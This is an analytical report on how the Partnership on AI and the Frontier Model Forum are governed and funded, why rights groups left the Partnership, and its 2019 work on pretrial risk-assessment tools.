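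Until 2026, the chair of the Partnership on AI always came from a founding company. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is listed as chair in every return from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him. In 2026 the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC. The two vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist of the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, a research group.

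The Partnership on AI reported that two directors joined in 2025, Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough. Colclough's consultancy, the Why Not Lab, works with trade unions. Her appointment partly makes up for the absence of unions, because a single director can raise a question that no partner would. Grantable's *Partnership on Ai to Benefit People and Society*, another compilation of filings, also lists several academics, including Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist.

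If a board's seats are split equally between companies and everyone else, civil society has fewer seats than companies, because the non-company half also includes broadcasters, universities and foundations, whose interests may differ from those of a rights group. If such a board decides by majority, the non-company directors can block a proposal by all voting against it, but the civil-society directors cannot block one on their own.

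The board approves the overall research programme and strategy, but directors do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership explains this as protection against companies that might want to suppress a recommendation that would cost them money. The safeguard is sensible, and many research charities have something similar. However, it also prevents a civil-society director from insisting on a recommendation, and it leaves decisions about content, including the wording of guidance, to staff, steering committees and working groups. The rule on equal seats applies to the board, and the governance statement includes no commitment to an equal split in any of these other groups.

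In 2025 the Partnership also created the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers who advise on the rigour and independence of its work. The council can improve reports, but it has no evident power to stop them and its members are experts, so it does not change the balance between companies and affected people.

A score of 1 for procedural fairness is about right, judging by the Partnership's formal rules. These are more than a gesture, since the companies cannot simply outvote everyone else, but partners have no vote and civil society has no seats or veto of its own. The score does not cover whether non-profits have any power in practice, on which former participants have strong views.

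### How the Partnership pays its way

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. The annual report gives no total for the year, but the Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, reports revenue of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million. If revenue in 2025 was similar, companies gave a little under $5 million.

The main safeguard is that the Partnership treats its primary corporate funding as support for general running costs, not earmarked for a particular purpose such as a report on synthetic voices. It legally classes this funding as a donation rather than a payment for services. A company that gives $300,000 therefore cannot direct the money towards research it likes or withdraw it from a report it dislikes.

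A corporate donor can still decide not to give again. Contributions are annual, and a director of the Partnership knows without being told that a report that angers several large donors may cost it money next year. The word "primary" also leaves room for secondary corporate gifts on other terms. The percentages don't show how much of the corporate half comes from the largest donors. Twenty companies giving similar amounts would have much less influence over the Partnership than two companies giving nearly all of it.

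The Partnership's reserves would soften such a loss, but they are smaller than they used to be. The founding companies gave it multi-year grants at the start, and by the end of 2018 it had net assets of $13.9 million. Five consecutive annual deficits reduced these to $6.6 million by the end of 2023, and a surplus in 2024 raised them to $7.2 million, or about ten months of spending. The Partnership therefore could not go on for long at its present size if the companies stopped giving, though this is not evidence that a donor has ever changed a recommendation.

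Philanthropic money is the obvious way to offset the influence of company funding. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a fund to which several philanthropies contribute. The grant equals about 6% of the Partnership's 2024 revenue, which is useful but far too little to replace the companies' money. Foundations also have their own preferences, but having both kinds of donor makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms.

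### Why the headcount is misleading

Companies make up 18% of the Partnership on AI's partners, but they hold roughly half of the board seats and provide 53% of the revenue. Rights and advocacy groups make up 12% of the partners and have no reserved board seats. The partner list therefore accurately shows who takes part in the Partnership's discussions, but it greatly understates companies' power to end them.

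Counting non-profits as independent of companies makes this worse. Humanity AI's grant went to what the Partnership's announcement calls "civil society organizations", including the Partnership itself. If another AI body admitted the Partnership as a civil-society member, it would count the Partnership as independent, although companies provide over half of the Partnership's income. The same caution applies to the Partnership's own list, which includes the foundation of a software trade association and the charitable arm of one of the Partnership's founders.

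Suppose a steering committee has three companies and seven non-profits. Two of the seven are business associations, and two others get most of their money from the three companies. Non-profits outnumber companies seven to three, but only three of the ten members have no substantial financial tie to the industry.

A non-profit can take a company's money and remain independent of it. Some rights groups accept corporate donations and sue the donors' competitors, or occasionally the donors. An evaluator can reasonably ask each non-profit on a committee to disclose how much of its income comes from companies on the same committee. That figure would be easy to publish and far more informative than the total number of partners.

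The list can also overstate involvement. Membership takes little effort to keep up, and an organisation that joined for one project may stay listed for years without attending anything. Six active rights organisations might have more influence than seventeen mostly silent ones. Attendance records for steering committees, or the names of those who commented on each draft, would be better evidence of involvement than either number.

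Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier models, belongs to the Forum but not to the Partnership, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on the Partnership's first full board before Anthropic existed. The other five Forum members belong to both. Most frontier companies are therefore members of one body that includes civil society and one that does not, and they can decide which questions to take to each.

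### The six companies in the Forum

The Forum's members are its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Amazon and Meta, the only companies to have joined later. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated news list on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

A company has to meet three sets of conditions, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

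- It must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record on safety. This includes acknowledging in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and having a review process that can delay or suspend the release of a model. It must also support outside evaluations and independent research.
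- It must take part in the Forum's activities and pay towards its safety work for at least three years.

The membership rules have become stricter since the launch. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that the founders were then looking for companies dedicated to safety and willing to share research. A published guideline gives outsiders something to read and criticise, which matters because companies can easily claim to be dedicated to safety.

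For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The comparison may use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad enough that a developer several months behind the leaders can still qualify.

At least five companies outside the Forum may therefore be capable enough to qualify for membership. xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok, which a July 2026 comparison by the safety group FAR.AI placed among four leading models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, discusses strong new models from the French company Mistral and the American start-up Reflection, and names the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, which make the Kimi and GLM models, as competitors near the front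 of the field. Their capability does not show whether these companies have applied or would meet the Forum's safety conditions.

The Forum's board consists solely of one representative from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. At least four of the six work in policy or external affairs, and none has a research title. This is normal for a trade association's board, but it weakens the idea of the Forum as a group of engineers sharing findings. Engineers may write the guidance, but most of the people who oversee it are responsible for their companies' relations with governments.

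Outsiders take part at the Forum's invitation. The founders promised an advisory board in 2023, but none appears in the annual report. Biosafety experts from outside the member firms joined working-group meetings every two months, and the discussions informed three papers on biological risk. In November 2026 the Forum went further by inviting outside experts and organisations to comment on a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. They can comment until 21 December, after which the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members", with no further role for the outsiders who objected to the ratings (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

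The Forum therefore scores 1 for inclusion, because it has started to consult, and 0 for procedural fairness, because no outsider can block, delay or formally vote on anything. The Forum could not claim that its guidance is based on the agreement of people outside the six companies.

Fees from member firms pay for the Frontier Model Forum's operations. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, about a third of what the Partnership takes in. These amounts are tiny for companies of this size, and the members already control the board, so the fees give them little extra leverage.

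The four founding companies and several outside donors contributed to the related AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for research grants. The outside donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant went to SecureBio, a non-profit that built a test of whether AI models can help users with practical problems in virology.

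The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. The change appears to have been unplanned, but it made the fund less independent. Researchers who want money from the fund to test frontier models now apply to an association controlled by the makers of those models. The Forum could restore some independence by letting an outside panel choose the recipients and publishing the panel's reasons.

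### Whether a narrow task justifies a narrow membership

The Forum's defenders have a good answer to much of this. Its work concentrates on severe risks, and some of the relevant information is dangerous. A company that discovers a way to make a model assist with a cyberattack should tell other developers quickly and tell almost nobody else. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, argues for trusted channels that concentrate on the most meaningful information instead of the largest volume. Adding 135 organisations to such a channel would make leaks more likely and add little expertise, and most of them would have no use for the information.

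This is convincing for exchanging secrets, but less so for deciding which companies should belong. Meserole himself warns about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission and so copies the abilities but not the safeguards. If the developer then releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. The developers most likely to do this are outside the Forum, so its six members cannot prevent that misuse through their own precautions alone.

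FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some idea of how large such gaps can be. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. xAI, which makes Grok, is not a Forum member, which supports the case for a wider membership. But Google, which makes Gemini, helped found the Forum, so admitting xAI would not by itself have fixed the problem.

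There are practical obstacles to admitting everyone who matters. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and export controls limit what American companies may share with foreign ones. Meserole asks for clearer guidance on both. A Chinese member would raise hard questions under export controls, and some firms would probably share less if one joined. Lowering the safety conditions to admit careless developers would also remove a reason for them to improve. One could reasonably prefer a small group with high standards, provided it publishes whatever outsiders can safely use.

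Some of the Forum's work does not involve secrets, which is a harder problem for the defence. In March 2025 it published a proposal, reflecting its member firms' preliminary thinking, on which results of biological safety tests companies should release to the public, show only to trusted experts or keep to themselves. The rule for deciding what to publish is safe to make public even if an individual result is too dangerous to release. Companies have an interest in that rule because an alarming result may embarrass them. Public-health officials and independent biologists also have a stake in it, and the narrowness of the task does not explain why six companies should settle it among themselves.

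The membership conditions go beyond security. A firm must acknowledge risks to society as well as to public safety, and support independent studies of AI's effects on society. If those effects are relevant to whether a firm is fit to join, it is hard to argue that people who know about them should be excluded from the organisation.

A narrow membership doesn't require a board made up entirely of members. Hospitals keep patients' records confidential and still have outside members on their ethics committees. The Forum could leave its channel for vulnerabilities unchanged and give a few independent people, bound by confidentiality where necessary, a vote on guidance that affects the public. These people could include a biosecurity researcher with no industry funding and someone from a public-health agency. The advisory board promised in 2023 would have been a weaker version of this arrangement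 and would not have required any company to share a secret with a competitor.

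## Civil-society departures from the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights campaign group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a partner. It published its resignation letter and seems to be the only rights group that has publicly explained leaving. Its account is valuable because the Partnership's bylaws show how many seats non-profits have, but not whether the companies listen to them.

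### Access Now's resignation

Access Now joined the Partnership hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and would need binding safeguards behind them. The group had some experience of mixed forums, since one of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the European Union's expert group on AI and had contributed to its ethics guidelines.

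In its resignation letter, Access Now thanked the Partnership for the chance to meet and learn from others, but said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had hoped to influence how companies behave, but it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed "the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically.

In the letter, Access Now also described a disagreement about substance. It wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit, instead of an approach based on ethics or risk management. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It wrote that the partners' views differed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now's work and could not be reconciled with its positions.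 It preferred to put its effort into bans, which more governments were considering.

The letter gives no examples of rejected proposals or ignored comments, so it is hard to know what "smaller role" meant. Non-profits made up more than half of the partners, so it can't have meant that they were outnumbered. A year is also a short time to change a large company. But Access Now was well placed to know whether companies consulted it, so its testimony on that point deserves weight.

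Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through the technology news site VentureBeat. She said that the Partnership worked closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, that its programmes had been running for only two years, and that changing industry practice takes time. She cited as early evidence the "incremental choices" that companies had made because of their involvement. She gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest, which the Partnership oversaw, to build software that detects deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies that had taken part.

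This is a weak answer to the charge that no company had changed its attitude. In an earlier VentureBeat interview, *Partnership on AI’s Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, Lyons had said the Partnership was trying to push companies to behave "in ways that they're not naturally inclined toward". A company that runs a social network already has good reasons to want better deepfake detection, so joining the contest looks more like coordination than a change of mind. The unnamed companies may be better examples, but outsiders cannot check them. Lyons hoped for clearer results within a year. She left the Partnership at the end of January 2021 (Lyons and Horvitz, *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*), and nothing public connects her departure with Access Now's.

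### The dispute over facial recognition

Facial recognition was a difficult issue for the Partnership, which works by consensus, because important partners were on opposite sides. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had led or supported bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the Partnership's founders, were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

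In February 2020 the Partnership on AI published an explainer on facial recognition for policymakers and the public that took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and that it will not always be best placed to take a stance. The Partnership tries to make sure debates are well informed and its partners talk to one another directly.

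There is a good case for staying neutral, since a legislator may get more from a description that both the ACLU and Amazon accept than from either one's campaign material. However, the Partnership had not stayed neutral about other contested uses of AI. In 2019 it published a report on the risk-assessment software that American courts use when deciding whom to detain, and called for authorities to meet minimum requirements before continuing to use the software. In April 2020 it argued that federal prisons should not use a tool called PATTERN to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An earlier version of PATTERN had given the lowest risk score to 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men. In its annual report, the Partnership described this work as "Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse".

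Racial bias and serious consequences for the people a system misjudges are also the main objections to police use of facial recognition. One difference is that a government agency used PATTERN, while two of the Partnership's founding companies sold facial recognition. Lyons also acknowledged that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power. A week before Access Now's letter became public, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that four of the founders, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, were monopolies.

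A few topics are a small sample, and there is no public evidence that Amazon or Microsoft blocked a position. They may not have needed to, since it was obvious that the partners would not agree on a ban. The Partnership did give some advice about the founders' products. In June 2020 it published twelve principles for how social media platforms should label manipulated media. Those principles concern how a company should run a product, whereas Access Now was asking whether a product should exist at all.

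Also in June 2020, during the largest protests in American history, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to US police. Lyons did not cite these decisions as examples of the Partnership's influence. The timing suggests that public pressure achieved in weeks what discussion inside the Partnership had not, although both decisions fell well short of the ban Access Now wanted. Access Now's decision to campaign outside the Partnership was therefore a reasonable tactic, whether or not the Partnership had treated it fairly.

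### Who else has left

Several other rights organisations have disappeared from the Partnership's lists of partners. The table tracks six organisations across five Partnership annual reports: the *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), the next report (February 2021), the *2023 Annual Report* (2024), the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the report for 2025.

| Organisation | Joined | January 2020 | February 2021 | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report | Public reason for leaving |
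|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | About 2019 | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Resignation letter |
| Amnesty International | October 2017 | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known |
| UNI Global Union | By January 2020 | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | May 2017 | Listed | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known |
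| Center for Human Rights Science, Carnegie Mellon University | May 2020 | Not yet a partner | Listed | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known |
| Human Rights Watch | May 2017 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known |

Amnesty's reasons for leaving are unknown, but it is the most likely group to have shared Access Now's. Doteveryone's *We’re joining the Partnership on AI* (2017) named Amnesty among the organisations joining that October, and VentureBeat still counted it as a partner three years later. If VentureBeat was right, Amnesty left within about four months of Access Now. The two groups had also worked together on the Toronto Declaration of 2018, which Access Now described as the first product of a joint project on human rights and new technology.

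Human Rights Watch's departure is harder to date. Smith, in *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits*, reports that it joined in May 2017 with EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It was missing from the Partnership's own list in January 2020, but VentureBeat still named it as a partner that October. Either VentureBeat relied on out-of-date information or the list was incomplete. If the list was right, Human Rights Watch left at least eight months before Access Now resigned, so it cannot have been following Access Now's example.

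EFF left, or let its membership lapse, between February 2021 and the publication of the 2023 report. The Partnership said in *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) that it had renewed its process for working with partners that year, partly to define its relationship with them more clearly. If EFF had already stopped taking part, it might not have signed up again, but its reason is unknown.

UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, is on the first list but not the second. Its representative, Christina Colclough, had praised the Partnership in the January 2020 report for offering "invaluable spaces for us to meet". She returned as a director in 2025, which makes a bitter break with the union seem less likely but does not explain why the union left. Small policy teams often depend on one interested person, and an organisation's involvement can end when that person changes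 jobs.

All these inferences depend on lists that contain mistakes or gaps. An undated list on the Partnership on AI's older website includes neither Facebook nor Google, although both were founders and appear in all five annual reports. The 2024 report omits six organisations that appear in both the 2023 and 2025 reports: the Future of Life Institute, Meedan, and the Ford, MacArthur, MetLife and Surdna foundations. The Ford Foundation had not cut ties with the Partnership, because one of its staff, Lori McGlinchey, joined the board in 2024. Salesforce is missing from the 2025 report's list, even though its chief ethical officer praises the Partnership's steering committee on business uses of AI in that report.

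An absence from one list therefore proves little. But Amnesty and UNI Global Union are missing from four successive annual lists, EFF from three and Human Rights Watch from all five, so all four have almost certainly left the partnership, though when and why they left is uncertain.

### EFF's earlier exit from a similar body

EFF did explain its earlier departure from the Global Network Initiative, which it had helped to found in 2008. Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics work together in the Initiative on privacy and free expression. The Initiative arranged independent assessments of how companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo protected users' rights. EFF resigned in October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

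In its letter, EFF (2013) said that companies could not discuss secret government orders even with fellow members. EFF could therefore no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about their own security. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly introduced.

EFF gave the Initiative much of the credit for making the companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many now published reports on government requests. It did not accuse the companies of refusing to listen, and it supported the groups that chose to stay. In a press release about the decision, EFF said it would continue to advise the Initiative and deal with companies directly, as an outsider.

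A rights group can leave a body that has changed how companies behave. EFF thought the discussions had been productive, but it left because the companies were no longer free to say what they knew, and nobody can deliberate properly when one side must hide relevant facts. Access Now, by contrast, said that talking to companies had made no difference, and did not allege that they were hiding anything.

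EFF was also protecting its reputation, because a rights group's signature makes a joint statement more credible. The same problem arises at the Partnership, which VentureBeat found rarely disclosed which partners had contributed to its policy papers. The public can see that a group is a partner, but not whether it supported, opposed or even read a given paper. Leaving is therefore one of the clearest ways for a group to show disagreement.

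EFF showed in 2013 that it was willing to publicise a departure on principle. Its apparent silence when it later left the Partnership makes a more ordinary explanation, such as a change in priorities, slightly more likely. Its reasons for the 2013 departure are not evidence of why it left the Partnership.

### The groups that stayed

On a fairly strict count, 15 rights, advocacy and worker groups were partners in January 2020, and 11 of them were still listed in the 2025 report. Five of the 11 appear in all five annual lists: the ACLU, the AI Now Institute, Article 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology and WITNESS. The other six still listed in 2025 are GLAAD, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the Mozilla Foundation, PolicyLink, United for Respect and Upturn.

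Companies were more likely than civil-society groups to drop off the partner list. Excluding the New York Times, 22 companies were partners in January 2020, and only 10 of them were still listed in the 2025 report. Those no longer listed include Accenture, Baidu, PayPal and Samsung. The news item *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* attributed Baidu's exit to membership fees and its finances. Some of the start-ups may have been bought or closed. The figures therefore do not support the idea of a general walkout by rights groups.

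The lists do not show that the remaining groups were satisfied, since a non-profit can stay on the list after losing interest. Evidence that a group takes part is more informative. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU served on the Partnership's steering committee on AI safety, called its guidance on releasing large AI models "a critical contribution to public discussion", and joined the board in 2024. Amba Kak of AI Now sat on its philanthropy committee. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, ran meetings with the Partnership in 2021 on who in Africa and South America should have access to tools for detecting manipulated media. It later wrote a case study for the Partnership's guidance on synthetic media. For Article 19 and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the lists show little more than that they did not leave.

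WITNESS may have stayed because its aims fit what the Partnership can deliver. Rights groups and companies can agree that people should know when a video is fake, and then work out how to tell them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) joined with a demand closer to Access Now's. Its research director, Patrick Ball, said that people should refuse to use AI when its decisions are likely to be biased, and that the group would explore this with the Partnership (HRDAG, 2019). The Partnership's work on courts and prisons matched that concern, and the group has remained a partner.

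Other advocacy groups joined after Access Now's letter became public. Creative Commons, Data Privacy Brazil, the Eticas Foundation and TechEquity Collaborative were partners by the time of the 2023 report, and Thorn, which works on child protection, joined in 2025. They evidently thought membership worth trying despite the public letter. But new partners are nearly always hopeful, as Access Now was, so their opinions after two or three years would be better evidence than their decision to join.

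The Partnership's own totals do not show whether civil society's role has grown. Its 2023 report lists 74 civil-society partners, 19 industry partners and 26 university partners, but it counts OpenAI as civil society.

### How to interpret a departure

A resignation may be evidence that deliberation has failed. If a group gave its reasons and the companies ignored them, the body did not meet the standard of consensual orientation, however many non-profits took part. Access Now's remark about the lack of systematic consultation suggests such a failure, but an evaluator would need agendas, successive drafts and the companies' replies to confirm it. If Access Now proposed a ban in a working group and the delegates from Amazon and Microsoft answered with arguments, there was at least some deliberation, even if nobody changed position, whereas there was none if the proposal never reached an agenda.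 Accounts from the ACLU would be especially useful, because it also supported bans but stayed. If it too remembers companies ignoring its arguments, the fault probably lies with the Partnership.

The departure may instead reflect a mismatch between a campaigning group and a body that seeks consensus. A campaign needs a clear demand, which a consensus document can include only if everyone accepts it. Access Now already wanted binding safeguards before it joined, and the Partnership had never claimed the power to impose them. An evaluator could ask whether the group would have stayed for something less than a ban, such as a published statement of each side's position. The ACLU's example shows that an organization could support a ban and still be a member, and Access Now's work with the European Union's expert group shows that it did not reject mixed forums in general.

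A mismatch would not entirely excuse the Partnership. It had promised to influence companies' practice and to include people at risk of harm from AI, some of whom think certain products should not exist. If groups with this view cannot usefully take part, the Partnership is a poor place to decide whether to build a system, though it can still be a good place to discuss how to build one.

The most mundane explanation for the departures is scarce staff time. If one of a rights group's ten policy staff spends half the week on the Partnership, that takes 5% of the group's capacity, which might achieve more at a city council about to vote on a ban. Access Now gave a reason of this kind when it wrote about focusing its efforts where they would have most impact. Attendance records would help test this explanation, since a group short of time usually misses meetings before it resigns. It would also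 help to know whether the Partnership had offered to pay for the group's time. In 2017 the Partnership planned a fellowship programme for its non-profit members, which could have eased the shortage.

These explanations can all be partly true, and Access Now's letter contains some support for each. The mismatch has the best evidence, because Access Now's demands before it joined and its reasons for leaving are both on record. The failure of deliberation is plausible but unproven. The strongest evidence for it is Lyons's reply. She had every reason to name a company that had changed course because of another partner's argument, but her example was a contest that suited the companies anyway. For the groups that left without a statement, the evidence does not strongly favour any explanation. Their silence makes a protest somewhat less likely, because a campaigning group usually wants publicity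 for one, but a group may also keep quiet to preserve its relations with companies or donors.

Whatever their cause, departures make later agreement among the partners less meaningful. If the organisations most opposed to facial recognition leave, those that remain will find it easier to agree on how companies should use it. Someone who reads only the finished guidance could wrongly conclude that the opponents had been persuaded.

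## Whether the Partnership on AI deliberates about values

Whether a court may jail someone because of a statistical score is a question about values, because people who accept the same data can still disagree about what the state owes a defendant. Deliberation matters most in disputes like this, since a body that only coordinates its members can publish only what they already agree on.

### Four signs of deliberation

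Minutes would be the best evidence of deliberation, but private bodies seldom publish them. An observer can look for four signs instead.

| Sign | What deliberation tends to leave behind | What coordination tends to leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Changed positions | A participant revises its position and states the argument that persuaded it | A final text close to what the most powerful members wanted at the start |
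| Recorded dissent | A statement of what members disagreed about, and why | Silence on the disputed question, or wording vague enough for everyone |
| Named contributors | A list of the people or organisations that shaped the text | A general credit to members |
| Cost to funders | Some conclusions that would reduce a funder's sales or restrict its products | Conclusions that cost the funders nothing |

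Any of these signs can mislead. A company may make a concession it had already planned, and recording dissent may be a way to avoid a decision. A list of names doesn't show whose views were heard, and there is a decent reason to withhold it, since a Microsoft researcher may criticise Microsoft's products more freely in private. The hardest sign to fake is a conclusion that goes against the companies' interests. However, a good argument will sometimes favour the companies, so a single conclusion that suits them is weak evidence against deliberation, though ten years of such conclusions would be strong evidence.

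### The dispute over California's bail law

The best-documented test is the Partnership's work on pretrial risk assessment tools, which use a statistical formula to turn facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record into a score. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which replaced cash bail with these tools. EFF explained that every county would have to sort arrested people into low, medium and high risk of missing court or committing a crime that endangers the public. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, had to decide how judges should use the scores.

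In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the Council. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described the response in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use risk assessment tools at all, and they thought the draft statement treated a question of justice as a technical problem. One of them wrote that it seemed to validate risk assessment by suggesting that better data could fix it. Another warned that the Partnership was using the reputations of MIT and the ACLU to legitimise its work, and that no non-profit had any power in it.

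The researchers sided with a coalition of grassroots groups that included Black Lives Matter and the prison-abolition group Critical Resistance. The coalition argued that no formula can correct for the bias in data from racially unequal policing. If police stop Black residents more often, they arrest more of them, so the tool scores Black residents as riskier and judges jail more of them before trial. The draft listed conditions for using the tools responsibly, but the coalition denied that anyone could use them responsibly.

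Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, agreed with part of the criticism. In a message to the hedge-fund manager David Siegel, he wrote that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that don't work well, giving pretrial risk scores as an example. In January 2019, he and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become a form of whitewashing. Both said they had started with better intentions.

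Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership, explain why in public and form a rival alliance of universities and non-profits. A colleague suggested that the Media Lab take the money it spent supporting the Partnership and give it to groups doing more useful work on criminal justice. Ito did neither, and the lab was still on the Partnership's list of partners for 2025.

This account comes from one side. Ochigame left Ito's group in August 2019, just after Ito acknowledged taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and wrote as a critic of the whole field of AI ethics. But the article quotes messages from the time of the dispute, which are better evidence than later recollections, and Ito was complaining privately about a body he had chosen to stay in. The messages are good evidence that academic members felt the staff had weakened their input, but weak evidence of the cause, because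 none describes a company asking for a change. Staff who needed wording that dozens of organisations could accept might have produced the same draft without pressure from companies.

### What the Partnership published

In April 2019 the Partnership published a much broader document, the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Staff wrote it with suggestions or direct authorship from around 30 to 40 of the more than 80 partners, and especially from a working group on fairness, transparency and accountability. It sets out ten requirements, which the Partnership described as largely unfulfilled:

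- The tools themselves should rest on data that measure the right thing, correct for bias, and give separate scores for separate risks, such as missing a court date and committing a crime.
- The people who use them should be able to interpret the scores, see how uncertain they are, and receive training.
- Governments should match the tools to public policy goals, open them to outside research, keep records that let defendants challenge a score, and audit the results.

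The Partnership said that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten requirements. Even the first is very hard to satisfy, because courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but the data mostly show whom the police arrested. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although both groups use it at similar rates.

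The discussion of bias shows how a technical choice can contain an unstated value judgement. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are later rearrested. In group A, 50 out of 100 people receive a high score, while in group B only 10 out of 100 do. Of the 60 people in group A who are not rearrested, 20 had a high score (33%), compared with 4 of the 76 in group B (about 5%). The score means the same thing in both groups, yet the tool wrongly gives a high score to people who are not rearrested more than six times as often in group A.

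A designer could equalise these error rates, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing for everyone. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot meet both standards. The Partnership explained this conflict, called the choice a matter of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics, and advised courts to avoid tools that do extremely badly on either standard. Not choosing between the standards seems right for a private body, since the decision belongs to lawmakers, but it also means the partners did not have to resolve their own differences.

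The Partnership went further on detention. It reported that the experts it consulted agreed almost unanimously that current tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain people without an individual hearing. Its members had no consensus on whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone on a score alone. Some experts opposed the tools because they doubted that anyone could collect good enough data, and some members had objections that better data would not answer.

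The report also addresses part of the MIT researchers' complaint that the draft was too technical. It discusses whether a court should compare a risk tool with perfect fairness, the fairest tool that the available data allow, existing judges, or other reforms. Participants in the Partnership's discussions widely preferred the comparison with other reforms. For instance, if text-message reminders bring more defendants to court, a tool that predicts who will miss a hearing may be unnecessary even if it predicts better than a judge.

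The Partnership on AI's press release *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) gave policymakers two options: avoid the tools altogether in decisions to incarcerate, or find ways to meet the ten requirements. Ochigame's article does not mention the first option, though it was close to what the MIT researchers wanted.

The dispute has outlasted S.B. 10, the law that started it. A referendum campaign funded by the bail-bond industry put the law on hold, but California courts still use such tools. In 2025, the Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* opposed a bill that the council said would take away the option to use them. In February of that year, the Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) proposed a moratorium that would rule out AI in detention decisions.

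### Whether anyone changed position

The text changed after the objections. Ochigame credits the critics with one addition, an acknowledgement that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention, and calls it a "meek concession". The April 2019 press release contains almost the same sentence. The two options and the near-unanimous finding went much further than this addition. The critics' objections may have helped to produce them, but nobody has published the drafts that would show this.

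Partners' separate comments to the Judicial Council help show what they gave up to reach agreement. EFF, a partner at the time, published ten demands, at least six of which closely match the Partnership's requirements. EFF and the Partnership both wanted separate scores for separate risks, thresholds tied to policy goals, audit trails, estimates of confidence, independent evaluation and a ban on tools that vendors keep secret. Either EFF's arguments influenced the report or both documents came from the same discussions.

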